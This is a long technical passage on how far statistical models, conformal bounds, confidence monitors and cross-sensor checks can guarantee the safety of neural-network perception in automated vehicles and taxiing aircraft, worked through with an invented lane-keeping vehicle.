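Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that images in operation are distributed like the test images and that the test images are independent samples. Their model also uses one pass rate for the guard in all states, draws a new error in every step, and treats repeated camera readings as independent. A static misleading scene, such as the shining tar seam on the invented vehicle's road, can violate all of these assumptions.

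The distribution assumption fails if the 11,108 images contain no such seam, or contain it less often than the aircraft meets it. The rows of the matrix are then wrong for that taxiway, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. The paper's confidence intervals widen when there are few images, but they account only for random variation in sampling from the right distribution, not for sampling from the wrong one. The intervals also took far more computation than the probabilities, and for horizons of more than four steps their calculation did not finish within two hours.

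A small sample can also miss rare mistakes. None of the 2,101 left-pointing aircraft appeared as right-pointing, so the chain gives this mistake a probability of zero. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a sample of this size would still contain no such mistake about 12% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues left out these unobserved mistakes to make the intervals computable. In the one case where they could include them, however, the interval hardly changed.

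The model uses a pass rate of 82.1% in every state, but in the heading table the rate is 79% for aircraft pointing straight, 95% for those pointing left and 81% for those pointing right. The paper mentions that a separate rate for each state would be more precise. The 82% rate does not fit a static scene either, because as long as the picture barely changes, the guard accepts it nearly every time or rejects it nearly every time.

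This matters most for the repeated readings. The system aborts after ten failed readings in a row. If the readings were independent, all ten would fail with probability 0.179 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 30 million, which is why the paper finds that aborting is very unlikely. With ten nearly identical pictures of a stationary scene, the probability is close to 0.179, or more than 1 in 6. In the model, the aircraft also stays still until a picture passes, but a real aircraft keeps rolling while its camera tries again.

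The abort at least puts the system in a fail-safe state. A misleading scene that the guard accepts is more dangerous, because the network can repeat the same wrong estimate frame after frame. In the example above, the chain gives the repeated estimate "centre, pointing left" a probability of 0.036 in the second step, as if the first mistake did not make the second more likely. If the cause persists and the network repeats its answer, that probability is close to 1, and the path that ends in an unsafe heading becomes about 28 times as likely. The true factor is probably smaller, because not every mistake in the matrix comes from a lasting cause, but it cannot be estimated from a shuffled collection of images.

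### Splitting the data by lighting

A follow-up study with three of the same researchers shows how much a lasting condition can affect accuracy. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was in the centre and pointing straight, the network gave the right state for 964 bright images and estimated "centre, pointing left" for 44. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621 respectively.

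Watson and colleagues built a chain for each kind of lighting and ran it for two stretches of 20 steps. For comparison, they also redrew the lighting at random in every step, in proportion to the numbers of bright and dark images, as the original method implicitly does. The table gives the highest probability that an aircraft strays too far from the centre line, if it has at least a 90% probability of starting in the centre and pointing straight.

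| Lighting | Highest probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Redrawn in every step | 0.307 |

The pooled figure of 0.307 is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis by day and little more than half the right figure for one that taxis at night. An operator who relied on it would not learn that the system works tolerably in daylight but that nobody should use it after dark.

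Watson and colleagues also give a rule for trips whose conditions nobody knows in advance. Suppose that every scenario (a condition that lasts a fixed number of steps), starting from any distribution of aircraft states in a permitted set, has an error probability of at most ε and ends with a distribution in that set if no error occurs. Then k scenarios in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.03, the bound after 20 scenarios is 46%, so an error rate that is acceptable for one scenario can become unacceptable over a long trip. The bound is not tight, so the true probability may be lower.

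The method handles only conditions someone has thought of, because an expert must name each one and supply images for it. Within a scenario, the chain still draws a new error in every step. Splitting the data by lighting therefore accounts for darkness that lasts, but not for a seam that causes errors for ten seconds in bright light. The seam would need its own scenario and images.

Error counts can also help design the controller. Păsăreanu and colleagues take TaxiNet's controller as given, but their study builds on DeepDECS, a 2022 method by several of them that constructs a controller to meet stated safety requirements despite the network's mistakes. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes DeepDECS as relying on probabilistic model checking, and it adds a version for changing environments. When the network is updated, this version measures the network's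 uncertainty again and uses the result to construct a new controller while the robot operates. A controller designed for a particular pattern of mistakes has to be rebuilt in this way because the measured pattern no longer holds once conditions change.

### Confidence in each assumption

Engineers use the chain to calculate one probability for all trips before departure. During a trip, the vehicle's monitors provide more information, such as whether they have detected something odd. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) use this information to estimate, during operation, the probability that a safety proof still applies.

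The CoCo method has three steps. First, engineers prove the system safe under explicit assumptions, such as "the vehicle started in a permitted state" and "the measurements follow the model". Second, they build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and calibrate it on recorded runs so that the number matches how often the assumption holds. Third, they combine the outputs into one number. If the proof needs two assumptions to hold, the simplest way to combine their outputs is to multiply them.

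Ruchkin and colleagues prove how far one can trust the product. Suppose the product is x, and the two monitors' outputs differ from the true frequencies by at most e₁ and e₂. Under certain independence conditions, both assumptions then hold with probability at least

(x − e₁)(x − e₂)

or zero if either bracket is negative. The reason is that neither output can be smaller than x, because the other is at most 1. Each assumption therefore holds with a probability of at least x minus its monitor's error, and independence allows one to multiply.

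With both errors at 0.05, a product of 0.95 guarantees that the true probability that the assumptions hold is at least 0.81, and a product of 0.5 guarantees only 0.20. The product can overstate the true probability by as much as 0.30, which happens when the product is 0.55. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that low outputs of the product may not be conservative. Any limit on the overstatement also applies to the probability that the vehicle is safe, because the proof ensures that the vehicle is safe at least as often as the assumptions hold.

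They tested the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers:

- A toy car had to climb a hill within 110 steps, after rolling back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The proof assumed a suitable starting position and the gentler of two hills. There were 2,002 runs.
- An underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. In a third of the runs, on average, one of its fins jammed. There were 194 runs.

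In each system, one monitor estimated whether the proof covered the vehicle's state, and the other tested whether recent measurements fitted the model. The table gives the AUC of their outputs as predictors of whether the vehicle would stay safe.

| Predictor of safety | Car on the hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
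| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The product beat both monitors, though only narrowly for the underwater vehicle. However, it was overconfident. When Ruchkin and colleagues sorted its outputs into ten bands, the average output in the worst band exceeded the actual share of safe outcomes by 0.18 in both systems. They then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. This brought the product below the true share in every band for the underwater vehicle, but changed almost nothing for the car. The car's model monitor became more cautious on average, but less cautious in its outputs above 0.9, which are the ones a vehicle would rely on to keep driving.

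The method works best when a broken assumption usually leads to an accident. It did in these systems, where the car succeeded in only 18% of the cases with a violated assumption and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6%. The invented vehicle, by contrast, survives any isolated error, so a monitor of its bounded-error assumption would often give low confidence when the vehicle was in little danger.

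Ruchkin and colleagues treat the assumptions as independent, which they describe as conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. The effect of a shared cause depends on how the proof combines the assumptions. Suppose the proof needs two assumptions that each hold with probability 0.9. Independence gives a probability of 0.81 that both hold. If a single cause always breaks both together, the true probability is 0.9, so the product is conservative.

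But some proofs need only one of the two, and Ruchkin and colleagues mention redundant sensors as an example. If two cameras each work with probability 0.9 and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 0.99. If they always fail together because low sun blinds both, the chance is 0.9, and the vehicle loses both cameras ten times as often as calculated.

A shared cause can also make both monitors wrong at once. In both test systems, the two monitors use the same measurements, so one bad stretch of measurements can raise both outputs. Calibration does not prevent this, because it describes the average over the recorded runs, and a misleading scene may be rare among them. Neither system had a camera or a perception network, so the experiments do not test the method on confident misreadings of images. For the invented vehicle, engineers would need a monitor for the assumption "the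 error is at most 0.2 metres". An error predictor like those in the previous section could do this, but it would report high confidence in the assumption whenever it missed a large error.

### Error bounds for whole drives

The Markov chain needs a model of how errors follow one another. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one, does not need such a model if each complete drive counts as a single observation.

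Suppose the invented vehicle makes 99 recorded drives with an independent measurement of its position. The engineers record the largest perception error in each drive and take the 95th smallest of these, which is 0.2 metres. If the next drive resembles the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among them, so it falls at or below the 95th smallest with a probability of at least 95%. For N drives and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the recorded error with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

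With a probability of at least 95%, every error in the next drive is at most 0.2 metres, and the bounded-error proof shows that the vehicle then stays within 0.3 metres of the line. Errors within a drive can come in runs of any length, because only the largest one matters. Conformal prediction therefore removes the assumption that caused the most trouble in the TaxiNet model.

The remaining requirement is that the drives be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the next drive could just as well have been any of the recorded ones. Ninety-nine drives on one sunny day are not exchangeable with a drive in November. The recorded drives must also use the controller that the vehicle will have in service, because the controller affects which images the network receives.

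The guarantee also holds only on average over all drives, not for each kind of drive. Suppose the tar seam shines on 3% of drives and misleads the network on all of them, while the other 97% have small errors. A 95% bound can then be valid even though the error exceeds it every time the seam shines, so it doesn't protect a passenger who always travels at sunset, when the seam shines.

The method needs at least 1/α − 1 drives to give any finite bound at failure probability α. That is 19 drives for a failure probability of 5%, 999 for 0.1%, and 999,999 for one in a million. At an hour each, those 999,999 drives would take 114 years of continuous driving. Even then, the bound is the largest error in those drives, which may be more than any controller can tolerate.

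The 95% applies to the error bound, and the vehicle may be much safer than that, because a conformal guarantee counts a drive as a failure even if its only bad frame is harmless. Engineers could instead score each drive by another number, such as its longest run of frames with an error over 0.2 metres. If the 95th smallest of 99 scores were 1, then with a probability of at least 95% the next drive would have no two successive frames with errors that large. Engineers could also count only the frames that the monitor accepts, provided that the monitor and the fallback were active in the recorded drives. The bound would then apply directly to the errors the monitor misses, without requiring any property of the monitor.

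### Bounds that depend on the vehicle's state

A single bound for all situations is often too loose, because networks make larger errors in some places than in others. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the vehicle's possible states into regions and computes a separate bound for each, using the largest error in that region from each drive. With M regions, each bound gets a failure probability of α/M, so the total cannot exceed α.

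For the invented vehicle, suppose the error is at most 0.1 metres when the vehicle is within 0.2 metres of the line, and at most 0.3 metres elsewhere. With a uniform bound of 0.3, the proof guarantees only that the vehicle stays within 0.3 + 0.05/0.5 = 0.4 metres of the line. With the separate bounds, a vehicle that starts within 0.2 metres will be at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.2 metres from the line at the next step. It therefore never enters the region with the larger errors, and the guaranteed maximum distance from the line falls from 0.4 to 0.2 metres.

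For systems too complicated for such arithmetic, Waite and colleagues use reachability analysis. Software starts with the set of all permitted starting states and computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in. At each step it widens the network's estimate by the error bound for the current region. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe as long as the error bounds hold. The real trajectory stays inside the sets with probability at least 1 − α.

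They tested this on the same kind of hill-climbing car, now with a network that estimated the car's position from a grey image. The controller received the true velocity, because one image cannot show it. They used 500 of the 4,000 simulated drives to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 to check the result. With seven regions, the widest set had a size of 0.115, compared with 0.225 for a rival method that lets the bound vary with time instead of position. The average computing time rose from about 17 minutes to nearly an hour and a half.

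*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), an extension by the same group, lets the failure probability differ between regions. A region with large errors can take a greater share of the 5%, which lowers its bound, while a region with small errors can take less with little increase in its bound. The table gives results for the car, all with a 95% target. The total is the sum of the set sizes over 90 steps, and the figures for regions use freely divided probabilities.

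| Method | Total size of the sets | Largest set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.496 | 0.434 | 96 hours |
| Four regions | 5.254 | 0.166 | 111 hours |
| Seven regions | 4.362 | 0.114 | 283 hours |
| Bounds that vary with time, best version | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48 hours |

Dividing the states helps only with four or more regions, and it takes more than twice the computing time because the software must follow several cases at once when a set straddles a boundary. Dividing the probabilities freely helped with two regions but made practically no difference with seven, where dividing them equally gave a total of 4.360.

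Depending on the settings, between 94.7% and 96.1% of the 2,000 test drives had all errors inside the regional bounds. Figures slightly under 95% are consistent with the theory because the guarantee also averages over the random choice of calibration drives.

Both studies blurred the car's camera images, although the network had trained on images that varied only in contrast. Waite and colleagues present this as evidence that the method copes with out-of-distribution noise. The bound can be valid even when the network performs badly on unfamiliar images, but the calibration drives contained the same blur as the test drives. The guarantee would not have covered blur that appeared only after calibration. Waite and colleagues leave the step from a simulated or laboratory-tested system to the deployed one for future work.

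Dividing the vehicle's state into regions does not help with the tar seam, because the error at the same position beside the seam can be small at noon and 1.5 metres at sunset. Engineers could calibrate separately for low sun, much as Watson and colleagues separate bright from dark, but they would need enough recorded drives in that light, and the vehicle would need a reliable way to tell which set of bounds applies.

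## The case for checks independent of the network's activations

If the shiny tar seam produces the same activations as a centre line, no monitor that reads only those activations can tell them apart, even if its developers trained it on errors. Some researchers therefore ignore the activations and compare the network's output with other evidence. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) treats each module of an automated vehicle as a black box and tests only whether its outputs are plausible and agree with those of other modules.

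There is a theoretical reason to expect outside evidence to help. The limit that Granese and colleagues proved depends on V, the distance between the inputs that the network gets right and those it gets wrong. It applies to every monitor that uses the same picture, including a second network. A monitor that also has a laser scanner uses pairs of measurements, and V for the pairs can be larger than V for the pictures alone, but never smaller. In low sun, the seam may look like a painted line to a camera. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so it may register the seam and a painted line differently.

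### A second source of position

Suppose the invented vehicle also has a satellite receiver and a precise map, which together give a second estimate of its offset. Each estimate is normally off by at most 0.2 metres, so the two normally differ by at most 0.4 metres. The monitor raises an alarm if they differ by more.

Now assume that on every frame at least one source is within 0.2 metres of the truth, though nobody knows which. If the monitor accepts the frame, the other source is off by at most 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 metres. The average of the two is then off by at most 0.4 metres. If the vehicle steers by the average, the earlier proof keeps it within 0.4 + 0.05/0.5 = 0.5 metres of the line. In the form that the proof needs:

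accepted by the monitor, and at least one source within 0.2 metres ⇒ error of the average at most 0.4 metres

The proof now assumes only that the two sources are never badly wrong at the same time, which is weaker than assuming the network is right on every frame.

Engineers have built several checks that don't rely on the network's activations. Ferreira and colleagues describe a laser scanner that checks the geometry of a network's labelled image, and a second camera that helps find objects the first one missed. They also describe a system for taxiing aircraft that combines four monitors, using several sensors and conventional image processing. They point out that such checks mainly suit tasks that involve geometry. A simple distance sensor can confirm that an object is present but can't identify its class.

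The second source's error can also be arbitrarily large. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) mention in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* that satellite positioning can be unreliable near tall buildings, and that motion estimates from successive camera images can be wrong in crowded scenes. If the satellite estimate is far off on 1% of frames while the network is right, the hypothetical vehicle gets about 360 needless alarms an hour. If the satellite source were reliable everywhere, the vehicle could steer by it without the network. Comparing the two sources is most useful when both are good but neither is good enough alone.

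### Finding the faulty module

When two sources disagree, the disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which. To find how many modules are needed to identify the wrong one, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone use a result from research on computers whose processors test one another.

In this model, a working module always judges another module correctly. The verdict of a faulty module can be anything, and two faulty modules may approve each other. A set of *n* modules is *t*-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, provided that no more than *t* are faulty. This holds if and only if:

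- *n* is at least 2*t* + 1;
- at least *t* other modules test each module;
- for every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* modules tests more than *p* modules outside the group.

In a ring of five modules, module 1 tests module 2, module 2 tests module 3, and so on until module 5 tests module 1. If only module 1 is faulty, module 5's test of it fails. Modules 2, 3 and 4 work and test working modules, so their tests pass. Module 1's test of module 2 could pass or fail, because module 1 is faulty.

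A program can find the fault if it can assume there is at most one. The failed test means module 5 or module 1 is faulty. If module 5 were faulty, module 4 would have failed it. Module 4 passed it, so module 1 is faulty.

This reasoning does not work when two modules are faulty. Suppose that module 5 fails module 1, module 2 fails module 3, and the other three tests pass. Modules 1 and 2 may be faulty, in which case module 2 wrongly failed module 3. Or modules 1 and 3 may be faulty, and module 3 happened to pass module 4 correctly. Both cases fit all five results. The ring cannot identify two faults because only one module tests each module. If each module tested the next two instead, for ten tests in all, the three conditions would hold for *t* = 2.

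The theorem assumes only that there are few faults, not that they are independent. This matters for a vehicle that takes a majority vote. Suppose the invented vehicle compares its camera network, a second network on the same camera, and a laser scanner. Three sources can identify one fault. But if both networks mistake the seam for the centre line, they outvote the scanner, the only source that is right. Without the second network, the vehicle would at least have detected a disagreement and stopped.

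### Tests in a driving simulator

The 2022 study by Antonante and colleagues extends the theory to less dependable tests and applies it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo makes separate lists of obstacles from a laser scanner, a camera and radar, then fuses the three into a fourth. For each pair of lists, the monitor checks whether they contain the same number of obstacles, whether matching obstacles are less than 2.5 metres apart, and whether they have the same class. With six pairs, this makes 18 tests, which the monitor ran every 0.3 seconds.

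How many simultaneous faults the monitor can provably identify depends on what one assumes about the tests:

| Assumption about a test | Faults it can always identify |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever any output it compares is wrong | 5 |
| It may pass if all the outputs it compares are wrong | 3 |
| It may pass whenever any output is wrong | 0 |

The middle row covers two detectors that miss the same object. Antonante and colleagues describe tests of the kind in the last row as the easiest to build, and the worst-case algorithm in their experiments assumes such tests. The guarantee therefore does not cover that algorithm, and the only evidence for its performance is experimental.

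Their best method instead learns from data how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, then looks for the most likely set of faults. In ten simulated scenarios, with overturned trucks, hidden pedestrians and vehicles cutting in, it classified 93.3% of the possible faults correctly, compared with 84.9% for a simple rule that marks as faulty everything a failed test compares. Accuracy overstates how well the method finds faults, because most faults are absent most of the time. It missed about a third of the faults that occurred (67% recall), and 85% of the faults it reported were real. On the easier question of whether any output was wrong, it was right 88.5% of the time and the simple rule 89.1%, so the more elaborate method brought no gain for a vehicle that only needs to know when to stop.

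In another scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera network did not, so their test failed, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. In ten repetitions in different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

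But the alarm stopped as the car came closer, because the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the laser scanner's. The camera and scanner networks both missed it, so their lists agreed and the monitor raised no alarm. This lasted a few metres, until the radar, whose built-in detector is a separate system, picked up the deer again. The two networks made the same mistake even though they used different sensors.

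### How much sharing a check can tolerate

The deer scenario shows that two sources can make the same error, but not how often they do. Suppose again that the camera network's error exceeds its bound on one frame in 10,000, or 3.6 frames an hour, and that a second source is wrong equally often. The table shows how many errors the comparison misses, depending on what fraction of the network's errors the second source repeats.

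| Share of the network's errors that the second source repeats | Errors that pass, per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent errors) | 0.00036 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.036 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.36 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.8 |

If the two sources' errors were independent, they would coincide about once in 2,800 hours. If the second source repeats one in ten of the first source's errors, comparing the two is no better than using a monitor with an error recall of 0.9, and undetected errors are a thousand times more frequent than if the errors were independent. Repeated errors are also likely to come in runs.

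Two networks trained on similar data are unlikely to be completely independent. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two image classifiers that report the same wrong label, an error that comparing their outputs cannot detect. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the members of a group of networks should be "good", "independent" and "sufficiently numerous". Developers can vary the architecture or train each network to use a different aspect of the data. These choices help, but they cannot restore information that the image lacks. For example, if glare hides the centre line from a camera, every network that uses that camera is affected.

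The same limit applies to a large general-purpose vision or language model that checks the image. Its training data is much broader, so it may recognise a tar seam of a kind the lane-keeping network was not trained on. But it uses the same pixels, and if it cannot answer within a tenth of a second, it cannot check every frame. The share of the lane-keeping network's errors that it repeats is a better measure of its value as a monitor than its score on general benchmarks.

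Developers can measure this share for any second source by running both on labelled images, but they again need many errors. If they find 100 errors of the camera network and the second source repeats none of them, the true share could still be 3%, because a source that repeats 3% of errors would repeat none of 100 about 5% of the time. At 3%, about one error passes every nine hours, which is far from the first row of the table.

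### Checking the estimate against the vehicle's motion

A vehicle without a second sensor still has evidence that does not come from the picture. It knows its last command, and it cannot move sideways by more than physics allows. In the invented vehicle, the controller moves the vehicle back by half the estimated offset, so the next estimate should be about half the current one. Any deviation from this prediction has a simple form:

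next estimate − 0.5 × current estimate = (next error − current error) + disturbance

If both errors are at most 0.2 metres and the disturbance is at most 0.05, the deviation is at most 0.45 metres, so the monitor can raise an alarm whenever the deviation exceeds 0.45. When the network first mistakes the stripe 1.2 metres away for the centre line, its error jumps from a value between −0.2 and 0.2 metres to −1.2. The deviation is then at least 0.95 metres, so the monitor always detects the jump.

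A check against the vehicle's motion can catch the error only at the first wrong frame, because the estimates in later wrong frames fit the motion again. A system that responds to a single alarm by taking another picture and continuing, as with the repeated readings in the TaxiNet study, would therefore follow the stripe. The fallback has to stay active until other evidence confirms the position.

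An error that grows slowly never causes a jump. If a line splits off gradually, as at the exit in Mountain View, and draws the network's error up from zero by 0.1 metres a frame, the deviation is only 0.1 metres, well under the threshold. The controller follows the line, and the vehicle is 1 metre from the centre after 12 frames, or 1.2 seconds. During that time, the vehicle's estimated distance from the line never exceeds 0.2 metres.

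Adding up the deviations over several frames helps. Over *n* frames, the sum equals the total change in the error plus the total disturbance, so in normal driving it is at most 0.4 + 0.05*n* metres. With no wind or bumps, the growing error exceeds this limit at the ninth frame, when the vehicle is 0.7 metres from the centre. But if the error grows by 0.05 metres a frame, the sum never exceeds the limit, and the vehicle leaves its lane after 22 frames. The vehicle's commands and estimates alone cannot distinguish such an error from a steady side wind. A sensor that measures sideways motion would reduce the uncertainty about disturbances, and so the size of the error that can go undetected.

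Comparing detections over time also helped in the Apollo experiments. When Antonante and colleagues added tests between successive sets of detections, the best method's precision on the outputs rose from around 90% to 97%. For the silent stretch with the deer, they suggest assuming that an obstacle that has just left a sensor's field of view is probably still there.

### Outputs that cannot be right

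Developers often know of mistakes that a program can recognise from the output itself. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues turn this knowledge into short functions called model assertions in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020). Each function returns a number above zero if an output looks wrong. One triggers if a detected car vanishes from a video and reappears within a set time, and another if three vehicles overlap heavily. A third projects the objects found by a laser scanner onto the camera picture and counts those that no camera detection overlaps. Because it checks only the scanner's objects, this third assertion finds cars that the camera network missed but not cars that the network invented.

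The invented vehicle could use a rule of this kind if the network also reported the distance to the right-hand kerb. Suppose the kerb is 4 metres to the right of the centre line along this road. If the vehicle is on the centre line and the network mistakes the seam for the line, it reports that the vehicle is 1.5 metres to the right of the line and that the kerb is 4 metres to the right of the vehicle. Together these put the kerb 5.5 metres from the centre line, so the rule triggers. The rule would miss the mistake if the network also reported the kerb as 1.5 metres too close, and it would raise false alarms wherever the road widens.

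Kang and colleagues wrote each assertion in at most 60 lines of code and inspected 50 random cases that had triggered it. Between 88% and 100% of these cases were real model errors, depending on the assertion, with 98% for the one that compared scanner and camera. The assertions also caught errors about which the model was very confident, some at the 94th percentile of its confidence scores. Such rules can therefore catch some of the errors that DOCTOR misses by design.

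The precision measured in the driving test would probably be lower with a good detector. The camera detector used there had a mean average precision of only 10.6 out of 100 before further training, and when a detector is wrong that often, an alarm is likely to be right. The precision figures also don't show what share of all errors the assertions catch, because Kang and colleagues sampled only cases that triggered an assertion. Assertions that check for flicker or overlap would miss a misreading that stays consistent from frame to frame, like that of the seam.

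Such rules also depend on the frame rate. Kang and colleagues did not use the flicker rule on the driving data, because it had only two frames a second.

### Deciding which failures matter

Each extra check raises its own false alarms, and many of the real errors it finds are harmless, as in the example of the invented vehicle. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a step between detecting a failure and reacting to it.

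When a monitor reports a failure, the method builds an alternative scene that would explain it, such as the same road with the car that only the radar detected. A prediction program then simulates many possible futures for both scenes and scores the risk of each future, for example by how close the vehicles come. The method sets a threshold that, say, 95% of the perceived scene's futures stay under. It then estimates how likely the alternative scene is to exceed the threshold when the perceived scene does not. If only 3% of the alternative futures stay under it, this probability is at least 1 − 0.03/0.95, or about 97%, however the two scenes depend on each other. The vehicle reacts if the probability is above 90% after allowing for the limited number of simulations.

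Of 100 simulated scenarios with injected failures, 24 ended in a collision. The method raised an alarm in 22 of these, on average 4.72 seconds before impact, and in 5 of the 76 harmless scenarios. A rival method that assumes all road users steer towards a collision raised alarms in 23 of the collision scenarios and 71 of the harmless ones (calculated from the reported accuracy and recall). Filtering by risk therefore removed most of the needless alarms but missed one more collision.

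The method comes with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover its best results, which used a threshold at the 99th percentile and 1,000 simulated futures per scene. By the theorem's formula, 1,000 futures leave a margin of about 3.9 percentage points, which is too wide to locate a 99th percentile. Extending the guarantee to that threshold would require about 15,000 futures. At the 95th percentile, where 1,000 are enough, the method caught 23 of the 24 collisions, but only 68% of its alarms were justified.

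The calculation took 0.29 seconds on average, or about three frames at ten frames a second. The test was also easier than real driving in one way, because Antonante and colleagues built each alternative scene from the simulator's true positions with a little noise added. A real vehicle would have to build it from its remaining sensors, and the method assumes that at least one module has the right result. The method also starts only after a monitor has reported a failure, so if the camera and scanner both miss the deer and no monitor reports a failure, there is no alternative scene to assess.

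## How many wrong answers the monitors let through

If familiarity monitors missed very few errors, designers could ignore the misses and keep the simple bounded-error proof. The invented vehicle's network exceeds its error bound in 3.6 frames an hour, or 3,600 frames in 1,000 hours. To allow only one silent error in that time, the monitor would have to flag 3,599 of the 3,600 errors, an error recall of 99.97%. The measurements below fall far short of that, and some of the higher ones depend heavily on the choice of test images.

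### Handwritten digits

The 2018 experiment by Cheng and colleagues is the best place to start, because its digit images came from the same source as the training data. Their table doesn't give the error recall, but one can calculate it. At γ = 0, where the monitor accepts only on/off patterns that it has recorded, the steps for 10,000 images are:

1. The network misclassifies 1.19% of the images, which makes 119 errors and 9,881 right answers.
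2. The monitor flags 7.66% of the images, or 766.
3. The network misclassified 10.70% of the flagged images, or 82.
4. The monitor therefore catches 82 of 119 errors, an error recall of 69%, and misses 37.
5. The other 684 alarms are for right answers, so the false-alarm rate is 684 out of 9,881, or 6.9%.

The same calculation for all three settings gives:

| γ | Alarms per 10,000 images | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Error recall | False-alarm rate |
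|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng and colleagues also highlight that 31.66% of the alarms at γ = 2 (19 out of 60) were raised on errors. This figure is easy to mistake for the error recall, which is the share of errors that raise an alarm (19 out of 119). The 31.66% leaves out the 100 missed errors, which are the ones that can void a safety proof.

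The share of alarms that flag real errors also depends on how often the network is wrong. If the γ = 2 monitor kept its error recall and false-alarm rate on a network that errs once in 10,000 images, about one alarm in 260 would flag a real error.

As γ rises from 0 to 2, the share of alarms that are justified triples, but error recall falls from 69% to 16%. Cheng and colleagues raised γ until an alarm was a fairly good sign of a wrong answer. On this data, a monitor tuned this way misses most of the errors it could have caught.

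The alarms do carry information. The monitor's 60 alarms caught 19 errors, while 60 alarms placed at random would catch fewer than one on average. According to the paper's abstract, such monitors can report a significant portion of the misclassifications with a small false-positive rate. The digit table supports both parts of this claim, but at different settings of γ. At ten images a second, the monitor would raise about 2,500 false alarms an hour at γ = 0 and about 150 at γ = 2.

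If the hypothetical vehicle's monitor performed like this one, it would miss between 1.1 and 3.0 of the vehicle's 3.6 errors per hour. These figures are based on 119 errors, so the 69% could be off by about 8 percentage points either way. They also describe a single layer of 40 neurons, so they don't show what a monitor of several layers could do.

### One traffic sign

This calculation doesn't work for the traffic-sign rows of the same table, because the network's 3.27% misclassification rate is for all validation images, while the monitor covered only the stop sign. Combining their rates at γ = 0 gives an impossible error recall of 102%.

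The percentages do fit a set of 240 images, which gives these counts (inferred from the percentages, as the paper doesn't state them):

| γ | Alarms | Errors flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| 1 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Raising γ to 3 removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and lost only two of the eight detected errors, a much better tradeoff than on the digits. But the table doesn't show how many stop-sign errors the monitor missed at γ = 0, so the error recall is unknown. The counts are also so small that one more or one fewer flagged error would change the results considerably.

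### How novel test images raise the average

Guérin and colleagues measured error recall on a much larger scale. They used three standard collections of small images as the familiar data and paired each with nine other sets: three with novel classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with images changed by an attack. They tested six monitors on the resulting 27 pairings, using two network designs.

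They first simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flags every image from the added set and none of the familiar ones. In the 18 tests with novel classes, its median error recall was below 0.93, and it did worse on the altered and attacked images.

The networks' accuracy roughly explains the 0.93. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) lists test accuracies between 73% and 93% for networks from the same source. If a test contains equal numbers of familiar and novel images, a network with 93% accuracy makes 7 errors per 100 familiar images and 100 errors per 100 novel ones, so the perfect novelty detector catches 100 of 107 errors, or 93%. With 73% accuracy, it catches 100 of 127, or 79%. The detector's error recall also depends on the share of novel images in the test, because it catches errors only on those.

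The same effect hides how well a real monitor performs. Guérin and colleagues found that a simple box monitor caught 75% of the errors on average over the 54 tests, and 77% when they built the box only from training images that the network had classified correctly. About 68% of the alarms were justified in both versions. Results varied widely between tests, with a standard deviation of nearly 20 percentage points, but the gain from leaving out the misclassified images was consistent.

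Suppose the 77% came from one test with 10,000 familiar images, of which the network gets 700 wrong, and 10,000 novel images, which all count as errors. The monitor then flags about 8,240 of the 10,700 errors. It could reach that total by catching 82% of the novel images and none of the familiar errors, or 75% of the novel images and all of the familiar errors. The 77% average therefore doesn't show what share of the errors on familiar images the monitor catches.

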